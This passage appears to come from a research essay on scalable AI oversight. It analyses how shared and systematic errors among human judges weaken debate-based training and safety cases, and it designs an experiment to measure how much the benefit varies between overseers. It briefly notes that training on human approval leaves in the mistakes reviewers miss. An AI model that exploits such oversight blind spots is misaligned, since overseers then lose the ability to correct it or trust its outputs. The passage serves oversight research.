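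Training might also raise the gain directly, if overseers can learn to consider what the model knows and needs to be told. Riedl and Weidmann used AI raters to score participants' messages for signs of this habit, and found that people with higher scores did better with AI but not clearly better alone. The study only observed people who already differed, so it can't show that teaching the habit would work.

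Voting corrects mistakes that judges make independently, but not those they share. If each judge is right 85 percent of the time on ordinary questions, but only 25 percent of the time on the one question in ten that is very misleading, average accuracy is 79 percent.

| Size of panel | Accuracy if all mistakes were independent | Accuracy with misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
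| 5 | 93% | 89% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 90% |

Even an unlimited panel would stay at 90 percent, because the majority would be wrong on every misleading question. A single judge would get a quarter of those questions right, so voting makes the result on them worse.

The benefit in Khan's experiment probably depended on the questions, which were about short stories and could often be settled with quotations. Voting helped Bowman's participants much less on exam questions once they had all consulted the same model. Using people and models with different backgrounds should reduce shared mistakes, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI in research, warns that people and AI systems may still make related mistakes because they rely on the same literature and data.

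Overseers in a pool can also share a disposition. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Five organisations from one community might provide less independent evidence than five unrelated ones, although such ties don't show that an evaluator's judgments are wrong.

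### Random errors and shared errors in a safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider how much judges' errors would matter if a developer trained a model through debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Two copies of the agent debate each other, a model that imitates human judges picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy.

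The argument holds only if the human judgments are accurate enough and the imitation is faithful. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over many training rounds, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as a tendency to accept emotional arguments. This supports the view that ordinary differences between judges matter little.

An individual quirk becomes a systematic error if the developer always uses the same judges. Suppose that judges differ in how much they favour confident arguments, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. These differences average out across thousands of judges, but the average of ten judges will typically differ from the overall average by about 3 points (10/√10), and training would reinforce that error as consistently as a bias everyone shares.

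Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest trial debates to measure systematic error, and further work on the right number and type of judges. They also propose changing the protocol to let debaters block kinds of claims that people usually misjudge. This might help more than replacing the judges, since it doesn't require finding people who judge those claims without bias.

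### When experts disagree

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that hiring experts to make up for overseers' lack of knowledge won't be enough for many questions about AI safety. Current protocols break a hard question into parts and assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but some parts will still be hard to judge. For example, experts who all understand an experiment on a small model deliberately built to misbehave can still disagree about how much it reveals about a more advanced system.

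Assessors disagreed in a similar way about Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, they agreed that the model could do most steps of difficult biological work but was not a world-leading expert. Only some thought it had reached the level of a knowledgeable specialist. If a safety decision had depended on that distinction, the choice of experts could have changed the decision.

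When overseers disagree, a developer can at least tell that the judgment is uncertain, but nothing warns the developer if they all agree on a wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues expect such agreement to become more common when AI systems do the research, because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, as it does with ordinary raters. Ten research papers might also all depend on the same false assumption while seeming to provide independent evidence that a model is safe. If the reviewers share that assumption, adding more reviewers won't expose it.

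Bowkis and colleagues conclude that selecting and training judges, improving interfaces and structuring discussion will probably not be enough. They base this prediction on how AI systems learn and on past scientific errors, such as physicists' long belief in an ether that carried light. They haven't measured how often expert reviewers share mistakes about AI safety. They accept that breaking up a question helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

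To find out, they suggest having experts check non-experts' judgments, as in sandwiching, or using research problems whose answers became known only after the model's training cutoff. Either method would let researchers compare different kinds of overseer against correct answers.

### An experiment that would measure the variation

To predict gains for other populations, an experiment needs many overseers, each working with both the protocol and the comparison condition. A reasonable version would have 320 people in four groups of 80, divided by high or low skill and by mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Each person would judge 20 questions with debate and 20 with consultancy. The order and the questions would be balanced across each group.

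Before this, everyone would take a test without assistance. The researchers would fix the skill cut-offs in advance to avoid the selection problem in Bowman's experiment. They should not use the test scores to calculate the gain, because people who were merely unlucky on the test would then seem to improve.

The number of people depends on what the researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups,

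standard error of the difference in gains = 2√((τ² + 2σ²/m)/N)

where N is the total number of overseers, m is the number of questions each person judges per condition, τ is the true standard deviation of individual gains, and σ² is the variance of single judgments by the same person. The table assumes τ = 0.08 and σ² = 0.181. It shows roughly how many overseers a study needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect.

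| Questions per condition | Average gain of 5 points | 5-point difference between two groups' gains | Any variation in individual gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 135 | 535 | 470 |
| 20 | 80 | 310 | 140 |
| 40 | 50 | 195 | 45 |

With 320 overseers and 20 questions per condition, the study could detect a 5-point difference between the two belief groups. If the true standard deviation of individual gains were 8 points, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 10. A reweighted gain for an 80/20 mix of beliefs would have a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with 7 in the COVID-19 experiment.

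Comparing skill groups is harder, because a short test puts some people in the wrong group. With the spread in skill assumed earlier, a true 5-point difference in gains would look like 3.8 points with a 40-question test and 4.4 points with a 100-question test. Recruiting people who differ more in skill, such as laypeople and specialists, would also help.

The researchers should use at least 400 questions. If the protocol's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, using only 40 would add an error of 2.4 points to the average gain, however many people took part. With 400, the error would be less than 1 point.

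The 320 people would make 12,800 judgments, about twice as many as Khan and colleagues collected. If each judgment took 11 minutes, the average in the COVID-19 experiment, paying participants $20 an hour would cost about $47,000, not including the unassisted test.

The published data should include each judgment, with the question, the condition, an anonymous code for the overseer, and the overseer's test score and beliefs. Researchers could then use the mixed model described earlier to estimate how much the gains vary between overseers, and a developer could reweight the results to match its own staff.

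Reweighting still wouldn't show how much people unlike any of the participants would gain. The researchers could test how well its predictions generalize by recruiting 40 people from a real target population, such as contracted raters or laboratory employees, and predicting their average gain before measuring it. If each person answered 20 questions per condition, the standard error of the average gain would be about 2.5 points, so the test would probably detect a prediction error of 8 points but could easily miss an error of 3 points.
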